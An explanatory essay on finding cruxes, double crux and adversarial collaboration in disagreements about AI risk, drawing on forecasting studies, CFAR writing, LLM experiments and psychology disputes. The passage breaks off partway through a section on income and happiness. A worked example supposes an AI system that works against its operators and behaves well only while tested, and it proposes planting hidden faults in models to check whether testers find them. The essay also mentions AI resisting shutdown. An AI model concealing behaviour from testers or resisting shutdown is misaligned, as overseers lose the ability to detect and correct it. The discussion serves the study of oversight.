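# Finding cruxes and running adversarial collaborations in disagreements over AI risk

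## What is a crux, and why look for one in arguments about AI risk?

People who have closely studied artificial intelligence disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about how likely it is to destroy humanity this century. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who took the danger very seriously and eleven who did not, and asked each of them to estimate the probability (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The median estimate was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% in the skeptic group. Individual estimates ranged from 65% down to one in a billion.

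The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap is no surprise. But a 2022 tournament had already found the same kind of split. In that tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and skilled generalist forecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

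One proposed remedy is to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One supports uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and would stop supporting them if that turned out to be false. The other thinks this is wishful thinking, but would support uniforms if it turned out to be true. Whether uniforms have this effect is therefore a crux for both, and someone could study it.

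Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for more than seventy years, and if the worst forecasts come true, nobody will be alive to score them. A crux that can be settled by 2030 would give both sides something to check sooner and make them state their positions. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#200*, Ezra Karger of the Institute said that policy debates assume these risks are big enough to matter, but that it is very hard to find anyone who states the belief they start from.

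### Making the question precise

The larger question in 2023 was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year (roughly a hundredth of today's level). A war fought by AI systems that killed most of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

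Not everyone would draw the line there. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project broadly shared the concerned group's view of extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than those outcomes. Two people can therefore seem to disagree about AI because they differ on which disasters to include.

Operationalization removes that ambiguity by choosing the exact wording and resolution rule that turn an idea into a question with a checkable answer. This can take a lot of work, as it does for "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (Shlegeris, 2020), a talk to students, defined AGI as a thing that does "all the kind of smart stuff that humans do". That definition suits a talk but is too vague to settle a bet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update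 Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a version that people can bet on. The system must be on sale and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The question resolves "yes" when more than half of a standing panel agrees that such a system exists.

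Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They may know little about machine learning. Their record comes from questions such as whether a government will fall within the year, and most of the evidence for this skill covers horizons of two years or less. Their advantage is not obvious on AI and related subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

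A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event if another happens. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, experts forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

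Conditional forecasts make it possible to define a crux numerically. Under CFAR's all-or-nothing definition, a person whose crux is false gives up the belief that rests on it. Forecasters instead treat a question as a crux for someone to the extent that their forecast given "yes" differs from their forecast given "no".

The difference need not mean that one event causes the other. Suppose a forecaster would be more worried about AI if the United States passed strict rules on it by 2030. That forecaster may well think the rules would help, but Congress would probably have passed them after seeing something frightening, and the forecast reflects that too. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants answered this way, treating the event as evidence about what sort of world they would be living in.

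### Points or odds

The skeptic's 0.1% and the concerned person's 25% are 24.9 percentage points apart. In odds, they are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 333.

The choice of measure matters when someone changes their estimate. If the skeptic goes from 0.1% to 1%, the gap in percentage points barely changes, from 24.9 to 24, but the gap in odds falls from a factor of 333 to a factor of 33. The skeptic's estimate is now ten times as high, so they have surely changed their mind about something.

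The gap in percentage points can grow even when the ratio between two people's odds stays the same or shrinks. A discovery ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. It would take the skeptic from 0.1% to about 1% and the concerned person from 25% to about 77%. Both would have responded to the evidence in the same way, so the ratio between their odds would not change, but the gap in points would triple. The 2023 participants also forecast a milder event than existential catastrophe, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues call these forecasts closer than the ones about existential catastrophe. They are much closer in odds but further apart in points, with a gap of 31 compared with 24.9.

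The better measure depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a decision about how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. Odds are better for studying how people respond to evidence. The 2024 report on the exercise uses a logarithmic scale in its measures for a related reason, since it treats a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as often more meaningful than one from 15% to 18%. People who give a low probability may still be worried. One of the skeptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

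### Alice and Bob

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect crux with two invented people. Alice puts the chance of extinction due to AI by 2100 at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. The crux is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
| Chance of extinction if it happens | 90% | 90% |
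| Chance of extinction if it does not | about 0.1% | about 0.7% |
| Chance of extinction overall | 1% | 40% |

The bottom row is calculated from the others. Bob assigns a 44% chance to a world where extinction is 90% likely, which contributes 39.6 percentage points to his estimate, and the remaining 56% adds about 0.4. Alice's estimate gets 0.9 points from the growth world and 0.1 from the other.

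Alice and Bob mostly agree about what growth would mean for humanity, but they disagree about whether an economic boom will come in the next few years. If it does, both will move their estimates to 90% and the dispute will be over. If 2030 passes without a boom, Bob's estimate will drop from 40% to below 1%, leaving a gap of about half a percentage point, though still a factor of seven in odds. They could argue for months about whether machines would want to harm people without settling the dispute, because their disagreement doesn't come from that question.

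The real participants in the 2023 exercise also disagreed about whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median skeptic 2%. But learning the answer would not have brought the two groups together. With such growth, the median risk forecasts were 26% for the concerned group and 0.5% for the skeptics. Without it, they were about 20% and 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average leave a typical pair further apart. One concerned participant said explosive growth would lower their forecast, because it would mean that very capable AI had arrived and had not yet killed everyone. So the groups disagreed about how likely the boom was and also about what it would imply about the risk. The example of Alice and Bob works only because they disagree just about how likely the boom is.

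### What is not a crux

An argument need not be a crux, even for the person who makes it. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, describes someone who lists eleven points in support of a belief when only one is the real reason, so an opponent wastes time rebutting the other ten. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Crux* notes that critics often raise objections but would still reject the view if those objections were fully answered. You can tell whether a point is a crux by asking whether the person would change their mind if it turned out to be false. Shlegeris names a crux when he says he would give AI safety a lower priority if he thought whole-brain emulation, the running of a scanned human brain on a computer, was coming before AI.

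A question can be interesting and disputed without being a crux. In 2023 the median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, while the median skeptic thought it 10% likely. Yet the answer would not have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe, which was 21% for the concerned and 0.1% for the skeptics either way. By the report's measure, five other questions also made no difference to the median person in either group, including whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether AI alone would write five published review articles and five bestselling apps.

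These results should be read cautiously, because participants spent at most ten minutes on each of the six questions, and a poorly designed question can miss a good crux. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, which is known as instrumental convergence. But a question about whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030 moved neither group's median. One participant called their own forecast on that question "essentially meaningless", because it depended entirely on who judged what counted as a demonstration.

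Some events would alarm almost anyone, but hardly anyone expects them. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The same skeptic gave such incidents about a 1 in 400 chance, and would learn almost nothing if they didn't happen. Some people would still call this a crux, but Rosenberg and colleagues call it a "red flag" and keep the word "crux" for questions that matter after weighting the size of the change by its probability. By that standard, a good crux needs an answer that would change the person's estimate and that the person thinks is realistically possible.

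### What naming cruxes might achieve

The norm is that people who disagree should tell each other what would change their minds, and look together for questions whose answers would do so. CFAR recommends this partly because it is efficient. In an ordinary argument, each side guesses at the structure of the other's beliefs while hiding its own. People know their own beliefs far better than their opponents do, so both sides would save a great deal of effort by saying which points matter to them.

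The most ambitious hope is that views will converge. Alice and Bob identify the growth question as their crux, learn the answer, and end up agreeing. Anyone can check whether this happened by comparing their forecasts before and after.

A more modest goal is to find the source of the disagreement. Sabien sets this goal for the conversation, which succeeds once both partners accept the same if-then statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. Alice and Bob could get this far in an afternoon. Their estimates would still be 1% and 40%, but they would know to read about economic growth.

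Naming a crux can also commit people to a test in advance. This is the main idea of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do research together after agreeing on what evidence would count for each side. Bob has said that his estimate would fall below 1% if the boom hasn't happened by the end of 2030. If the economy still looks ordinary in 2031 and Bob is still at 40%, everyone, including Bob, can see that he hasn't updated as he said he would.

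One of these hopes can be met without the other. Sabien allows that two people may settle their crux beyond doubt, and one of them may then find that their larger belief has not shifted. Sabien counts even this as progress, because the pair have done more than agree to disagree. For anyone who wanted a binding test, it is plainly a failure, because the person got the evidence they said would change their mind and did not change it.

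## How does double crux work, and is there evidence that it does?

CFAR developed double crux as a class for its workshops. Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor who wrote the *CFAR Handbook* in 2016, explained the method to a wider public in a post dated 2 January 2017 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The post was originally titled "Double Crux – A Strategy for Resolving Disagreement", but the second half of the title is now "A Strategy for Mutual Understanding". Sabien presented the method as unfinished and admitted that the search for cruxes involved "some form of magic" that CFAR had not yet identified.

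### The procedure

Sabien gives five steps. Two people start by finding a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. They then make it concrete by defining their terms and picking a specific case. Whether Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday is easier to discuss than whether he should be more sociable. Next, each person lists their own cruxes, ideally before hearing the other's, and the two compare lists for overlap. When they find a shared crux, they imagine learning the answer and ask themselves whether they would really change their minds. Finally, they treat the crux as a new disagreement and repeat the process until they reach something they can look up or test.

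Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, doesn't endorse following these steps in order. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre reports that shared cruxes seldom come from comparing lists. More often one person makes a point and the other realizes that it would change their mind too. Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* therefore reduces the method to four checks, which a facilitator can make:

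1. Restate the first person's point, to be sure of having understood it.
2. Ask whether the first person would change their mind if the point were false.
3. Ask whether the second person believes the point.
4. Ask whether the second person would change their mind if it were true.

Double crux involves a disputed claim, A, and a crux, B. In CFAR's example, A is that students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms hide differences of wealth. Given everything else they believe, the two people between them hold that if B is true, so is A, and if B is false, so is A.

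Finding B is therefore useful only if B is easier to check than A, and sometimes it isn't. In a session run by Tyre, a pair arguing about whether advertising does more harm than good found a shared crux, which was how bad its harmful parts are. This met the definition, but one participant thought it just restated the original disagreement.

Double crux assumes that a belief depends on a few considerations, that the person who holds it can identify them, and that two people who disagree share at least one. Sabien also asks both people to recognize that they might be the one who is wrong, assume good faith, be curious, and accept that the question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it.

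A belief B can also pass the test for a crux of a larger belief A without being the reason someone holds A. A commenter on Tyre's post pointed out that the person may have come to believe B because they already believed A. Evidence against B would then count against A, but the original reasons for A would remain, and the person might end up more confused than persuaded.

### A conversation that finds a shared crux

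Suppose Carol thinks people would notice and correct dangerous behavior in AI systems before it did great harm, and Dave thinks they wouldn't.

They begin by making the claim concrete. "Dangerous behavior" could mean that a criminal misuses a system, that the system makes a mistake, or that it works against its operators, and they choose the last. They define great harm as a thousand deaths and set a deadline of 2035. Claim A is now that if an AI system starts working against its operators before 2035, the operators will notice and stop it before a thousand people die.

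Each then writes a list of reasons. Carol's are that companies test their systems heavily, that a system which misbehaves badly will have misbehaved in small ways first, and that companies would want to fix the problem. Dave writes that a capable system could behave well whenever someone is testing it, that companies are racing each other, and that the harm could come quickly. Carol's point about testing and Dave's about hiding both depend on whether testers can find a behavior that a system hides during tests. Carol thinks they can, and would give up A if she learned she was wrong. Dave doubts it, but says he would accept A if he learned that testers can find such behavior.

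Before settling on this crux, Carol and Dave imagine the answer. Dave pictures the testers finding the hidden behavior and notices that he is still worried, because the company might release the system anyway. He would have to change his mind about both the testers and the company before he accepted A. Tyre calls this a conjunctive crux and says such cruxes are common. Carol and Dave set aside the question about the company and narrow A to the claim that the operators would notice in time, which makes testing a crux for both of them.

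They also think of a study in which one group of researchers could train several AI systems to have a hidden fault, and a second group, who don't know what the faults are, could look for them. Carol predicts that the second group would find most of the faults, and Dave predicts that it would find few. But Dave objects that planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident. Carol disagrees, so they repeat the process with that question. They could investigate it by comparing planted faults with faults discovered in real systems after release.

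Carol and Dave still disagree about A, but they now agree about which evidence matters, and they would both want to read the results if someone ran the experiment.

### A conversation that finds none

Carol has the same conversation with Erin, who also expects a disaster. Erin agrees that testers would find hidden faults, so Carol's best crux is useless here. Erin worries that companies would keep selling a system they knew to be faulty.

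Carol has never trusted companies to stop by themselves. She is counting on regulators, courts, insurers, journalists and customers, and thinks pressure from any two of them would be enough. Erin makes a good case that regulators would be too slow. Carol accepts it but doesn't change her mind, because pressure from two of the other four would still be enough. Sabien foresaw this problem. If two people each have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough, Sabien advises them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best.

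Carol then asks what would change Erin's mind. Erin has about ten reasons, including the record of other industries, how quickly companies release new systems, and how many copies of each system are in use. Whenever Carol asks whether Erin would change her mind if one of these reasons were wrong, Erin says "a bit". By the end of the afternoon they have two long lists but haven't found a shared crux.

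### Many weak considerations

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that most reasonable people form their views on hard questions, such as whether God exists or whether the top rate of tax should rise, by weighing many considerations. Their view would often survive the loss of the most important one. If single cruxes are rare, shared ones must be much rarer, because both people need to have the same one.

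A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose Erin and Carol both start from even odds of a disaster and weigh the same ten considerations, each of which either doubles or halves the odds. Erin thinks seven point to disaster and three to safety, so her odds are 2⁷ ÷ 2³, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Carol agrees with her about six of the ten but thinks the other four point to safety, so her odds are 1 to 16, or 6%. Now suppose Erin adopts Carol's reading of the four disputed considerations, one at a time.

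| Considerations on which Erin has changed her mind | Erin's odds of disaster | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Four | 1 to 16 | 6% |

If Erin loses one argument completely, she is still 80% sure of a disaster, so none of the ten is a crux in the all-or-nothing sense. The two have to settle all four before they agree. Their odds differ by a factor of 256, not far from the factor of 333 between the median concerned participant and the median skeptic in 2023. Four modest differences of opinion can produce a gap that size without any single large one.

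Lewis adds that cruxes can be lopsided, with a question mattering more to one person's view than to the other's. For example, Lewis and Carl Shulman bet money on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, was doing good research. Lewis expected to think much better of the institute after losing, but Shulman might reasonably lose and still think well of it for other reasons.

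In the discussion under the post, Lewis proposed a way to check whether people's cruxes are real. If Carol would certainly reject A on learning that B is false, she can't consistently be more confident of A than of B. For example, if she is 60% sure that testers would find hidden faults, and she says her conclusion depends entirely on that, she can be at most 60% sure of the conclusion. If learning that B is false would only bring her down to even odds on A, the same 60% confidence in B would let her be up to 80% sure of A. Lewis offered a bet at 5 to 1, in the other side's favor, that people trained in double crux would break the rule that confidence in A can't exceed confidence in B more than a quarter of the time. If they do, what they call cruxes are just strong considerations.

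Lewis would rather people copied good philosophers. Each side gives the considerations that matter most to its view, and the two rank these by how much each person's confidence depends on them and how much they disagree about them. They discuss the most promising consideration first and move on when the next looks more useful, without expecting to settle the whole question. Lewis's evidence that this works better comes from watching able philosophers do it, and is no stronger than the evidence for double crux.

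### What the defenders say

Several people at CFAR replied that the all-or-nothing crux is an ideal, and that in practice a crux only has to shift a belief. Erin has no single decisive consideration, but she can still say which of the ten would shift her belief most and start with that one. CFAR's handbook allows for this, since it counts two people who are 60% and 90% sure of something as disagreeing. Lewis answered that a crux in this weaker sense is just an important consideration and doesn't need a new name.

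Lewis seems to be right about the definition, but double crux may still differ from ordinary argument in how people choose what to talk about. In an ordinary argument, Carol brings up whatever she thinks will persuade Erin, whereas if she were looking for cruxes, she would bring up whatever might change her own mind. Philosophers who rank their considerations by how much their own confidence depends on them already do this.

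Tyre's bolder reply is that a long list of considerations usually has a crux behind it. Suppose fifty factors bear on a question, and nearly all point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. That would be an extraordinary coincidence if the factors were independent, so some deeper "generating belief" has probably shaped how each person reads all fifty, and that belief is the crux. One CFAR instructor used gravity as an analogy. A person has many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them stop mattering if the person learns they are on the Moon.

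The argument is strong when the pattern is extreme. If people were equally likely to read each of ten considerations either way, the chance that Erin would read all ten one way and Carol would read all ten the other way is about 1 in 500,000. But their actual disagreement is milder, with Erin split seven to three and Carol three to seven. Under the same assumption, about 6% of random pairs would be split at least that far. Such pairs are easy to find by looking for people who disagree, which is how the Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants. A big disagreement is therefore a reason to look for a generating belief, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

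CFAR instructors disagreed about how many cruxes people have. One thought people surprisingly often have a single crux, because most don't carefully weigh lots of evidence. Another thought a typical belief has many, any one of which would overturn it. Lewis pointed out that if the first view is right and careful reasoners seldom have a single crux, someone who finds that they have one should worry that they are giving one argument too much weight. Two people who agree on a crux may both be making that mistake.

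The remaining defense of double crux is that it mainly improves people's attitudes and their understanding of each other. Sabien thinks a conversation is worthwhile even if the pair run out of time before finding a crux, because they will know each other's views better and will have practiced being willing to change their minds. Instructors also argued that telling people to be curious and open-minded has little effect, while asking them to look for cruxes makes them behave that way. Lewis suspected that the benefit comes entirely from good habits, and that people who have them would do just as well without double crux.

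Tyre's experience partly supports Lewis. Tyre guesses that about 60% of the method's power comes from being specific, and that about half of all disagreements disappear once people make them concrete. If so, much of the benefit comes before anyone names a crux. Tyre still thinks shared cruxes are common and very useful, especially when two people have to make a real decision together and have strong gut feelings about it, as when business partners decide whether to hire someone. Strangers arguing about the year 2100 are mostly not in that position.

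### What evidence there is

There seems to be no published controlled trial of double crux with people. Sabien writes in a note at the start of the handbook chapter that the method "has yet to receive formal study". That leaves workshop ratings, personal reports, and two recent experiments on AI models as evidence.

CFAR collected ratings from 124 workshop participants, who paired off, picked a disagreement and tried the method for about twenty minutes with staff nearby to help. Almost half (49%) said they had found a double crux, which is more than Lewis's argument would suggest, though the participants themselves judged what counted. On average they rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10. Those who had found a double crux gave it 8.1, only about half a point more than the 7.6 from those who hadn't. The ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind, or whether an ordinary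 friendly conversation would have done as well.

CFAR tried a comparison at one workshop, where instructors taught double crux to half of the group while the other half discussed how arguments go wrong and what a good one looks like. The instructors thought the people who had learned double crux did noticeably better afterward at resolving real disagreements. But only those people had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, so that skill may be what helped them. The instructors had also developed the method they were judging.

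Workshops may not be a fair test of double crux, because the skill takes time to learn. Tyre doubts that most participants pick it up in a class of about an hour, and needs roughly three hours to teach one person the basics. For a real disagreement, Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours, and spends most of that time dealing with defensiveness and working out what each person means. Tyre has seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases Tyre could recall were between CFAR staff, who knew the method very well and often shared goals.

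Skeptics on LessWrong kept asking for public examples, and a few members published accounts of their attempts. Lewis looked at two and found good habits of discussion in both, but no shared crux in either. A commenter on Sabien's handbook chapter raises another difficulty, describing an argument that was like people who knew no medicine arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have been reading about surgery. The same could easily happen to people arguing about AI.

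The closest thing to a controlled test used AI models in place of people. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. A weaker model acted as judge, reading the discussion and then choosing an answer. In the debate version, both models had to defend their first answer for five rounds. In the other version, which borrows from double crux, each model looked for the crux in every round and could then keep or switch its answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with crux-seeking discussions and 49.2% with debates.

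The crux may not be the reason for this large difference, because the crux-seekers could change their answers and the debaters couldn't. Testing whether naming a crux helps would require a third version in which the models can change their answers but don't look for cruxes. In a simpler comparison, judges who read separate advice from the two models, with no discussion between them, scored 57.0%, so most of the advantage over debate didn't depend on conversation. With one of the two pairs of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, separate advice did better than crux-seeking, by 59.3% to 56.5%.

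The experiment also showed that agreement can be misleading. The crux-seeking models ended up agreeing on at least 96% of the questions, but the judges were still wrong 38% of the time. Most of those errors must have come from what Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps", in which the model with the right answer gives it up and both settle on the wrong one. This is a serious warning for anyone who uses double crux on AI risk, where nobody can look up the answer afterward.

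The other experiment tested whether models can name their own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, many times each. They defined a model's cruxes as the factual questions on which its repeated forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They also had a model predict these cruxes. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed over questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

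To score the predictions, the researchers mixed the predicted and actual cruxes together, grouped equivalent ones, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. In the basketball games, 13% of the groups did, whereas 39% would have if the labels had been shuffled at random. The predictions did worse than chance because the two lists were mostly about different things. Cruxes drawn from a single finished forecast came much closer to chance, at 19% compared with 25%, but still missed many of the questions the other forecasts depended on.

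Reber and colleagues did not test people, who may know their own minds better than these models did. The study's measure also counts trivial and important cruxes equally, so the models may have missed mainly the trivial ones. Still, double crux depends on people being able to say what would change their minds, and nobody seems to have checked how well they can. If people are like the models, they should work through the whole question before naming their cruxes.

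## What is an adversarial collaboration, and how have they ended in other sciences?

Carol and Dave ended their conversation with an idea for an experiment. If they agreed on what each possible result would mean and then ran it together, that would be an adversarial collaboration. Scientists, mostly psychologists, have worked this way for decades and published what happened, so we have better evidence about how people respond to the results they asked for in adversarial collaborations than in double crux.

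### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to the idea of adversarial collaboration about forty years ago, when he and his wife, Anne Treisman, disagreed over the role of attention in a visual effect they were both studying. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes how he kept designing experiments that he thought Treisman couldn't explain. Each time, she agreed beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she found a plausible way to fit it to her theory within minutes, a sudden cleverness that Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit". The same thing happened to him when she designed a test of his theory and the result went against him.

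Kahneman still preferred adversarial collaboration to what he called "angry science", the usual exchange of critiques and replies in which each side caricatures the other's position and attacks the weakest argument in the caricature. He wrote a protocol for these collaborations, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published a version revised after hard experience in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

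Under that protocol, Carol and Dave would ask a colleague they both trust to be the arbiter. They would agree on the details of a first study and say which results would change their minds at least somewhat and how they would interpret a result they didn't expect. The arbiter would write all this down, because people later disagree about what they promised. The arbiter would also collect the data and could write the introduction to the dispute, so that neither side has to rely on the other to state its view fairly. Carol and Dave would commit in advance to publishing one article together. If they still disagreed, each could add a separate discussion, and if one of them refused to cooperate, the arbiter could publish with the other.

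Under the protocol, both sides should also assume that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose one more experiment, since people who dislike a result usually think of something else they should have tested.

Mellers and colleagues believed the method was new. Edwin Locke then told them that he had been the third party in a similar project in the 1980s between two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. The journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledging the earlier project.

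Designing the test together matters because bias can enter before there is any data. Kahneman thought that theorists, without noticing, choose experiments likely to support their own theories. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Liad Mudrik and Itay Yaron of Tel Aviv University looked at more than 400 published experiments on consciousness and found that they could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone. In an adversarial collaboration, each side pushes for the experiments most likely to contradict the other's theory.

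Barbara Mellers, the arbiter in 2001, later took the method to the University of Pennsylvania, where Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark have also worked on it. Mellers and Tetlock are better known for the forecasting tournaments in which they first identified superforecasters. Tetlock also co-wrote the 2024 report on the AI exercise.

### Agreement on the numbers but not on the theory

An adversarial collaboration can succeed by getting the two sides to agree on what they found, or by changing one or both sides' minds about the question that divided them. Agreement on the findings is much more common.

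The 2001 dispute was about a puzzle that Kahneman had devised with Amos Tversky. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled their picture of each type of person. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers used clear wording and asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. The phrase "bank tellers and feminists" is unclear because it could mean everyone who is either, as "friends and colleagues" does in "we invited friends and colleagues".

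Hertwig proposed a clumsier phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which can only mean people who are both. He predicted that estimates for it would be no higher than for bank tellers. Kahneman predicted that they would still be higher. Different groups of students each estimated one of the descriptions, and they gave these averages:

| People out of 100 who are... | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
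|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment came out as Kahneman had predicted, but both men were wrong to expect that a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists", would remove the mistake. Hertwig suspected that a question about high school teachers, which the students had answered alongside the main one, was distorting the results. He removed it in his extra experiment, and the mistake disappeared with the wording "and are", as he had predicted. In his own extra experiment, Kahneman included five such questions and had students rank all the groups first, and the mistake came back.

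Nobody disputed these numbers, and the two men agreed that extra questions lead people to compare one group with another. Hertwig also conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that in some conditions people don't judge by resemblance. But Kahneman wrote that two of the three experiments had conclusively refuted Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out. At the start of the article, its authors write that they had not agreed when they began, "nor do they agree now". When Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study twenty years later with 1,032 people (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*), the results for Linda favored Kahneman, but the results for a second invented character did not replicate.

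A much larger project tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the front of the brain broadcasts it to the rest. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters expect the network responsible for consciousness to be mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), and they agreed beforehand on what would count as a pass or a fail. Theory-neutral teams then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for between half a second and a second and a half, recorded their brain activity in three ways, and analyzed the data.

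Each theory failed an important test. Workspace theory predicts a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appears and another when it disappears. The researchers found the first burst but not the second. Integrated information theory predicts that certain areas at the back will stay active, and in synchrony with one another, for as long as the image is visible. They stayed active but not in synchrony.

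When the team presented these results in 2023, both sides offered explanations. Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, attributed the missing synchrony to limited sampling. To explain the missing burst, Stanislas Dehaene, the main developer of workspace theory, told Quanta Magazine that the participants had probably let their minds wander, so their experience no longer followed the image. Boly's explanation has some support. The study had only 12 electrodes inside the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that this might be why they found no synchrony. They reject limited sampling as an explanation for the missing burst, because they detected clear responses to the image's disappearance elsewhere in the brain. Those responses don't rule out Dehaene's explanation that the participants' minds had wandered.

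In the published article, the neutral researchers and each camp wrote separate discussions, and the neutral researchers declined to name a winner. The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 outside experts had signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and arguing that the experiment hadn't tested its fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues partly agree about the test. They could only check where and when each theory predicts brain activity, so a theorist whose predictions failed could change them and keep the theory's mathematics.

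Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together psychologists who disagreed about how political views relate to rigid thinking. Some thought conservatives were the most rigid, some thought left and right were equally rigid, and some thought the extremes on both sides were more rigid than the center. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania paid for part of the work. The team listed 44 ways that researchers had measured rigidity and dropped every one that any member objected to. The only measure left was how far people revise a belief when they see evidence. In the experiments, people rated the accuracy of political statements, such as that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, read some evidence for them, and rated them again.

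Across two studies with 6,181 people in total, conservatives revised their ratings slightly less than liberals did, and people at the extremes slightly less than moderates. On a scale from −100 to 100, each standard deviation of conservatism or extremism went with a difference in revision of about 1.5 points or less.

The whole team accepted the size and direction of these effects. But they had not set a threshold in advance for how large an effect had to be to matter, because they thought any threshold would be arbitrary. So those who thought conservatives more rigid could point to the direction, and those who thought the two sides equally rigid could point to the size. Bowes and colleagues expected people to do this, and they don't report that any of the adversaries changed their mind. Getting rivals to accept one measure out of 44 was an achievement, but without a threshold, nobody had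 agreed to a result that would prove them wrong.

### Cases in which people moved

Kahneman did change his mind in a dispute about income and happiness. In 2010, he and Angus Deaton reported from more than 450,000 survey responses that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported from 1.7 million smartphone check-ins by 33,391 working adults that happiness keeps rising well beyond $200,000. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) tried to reconcile the two findings in *Income and emotional well-being*.

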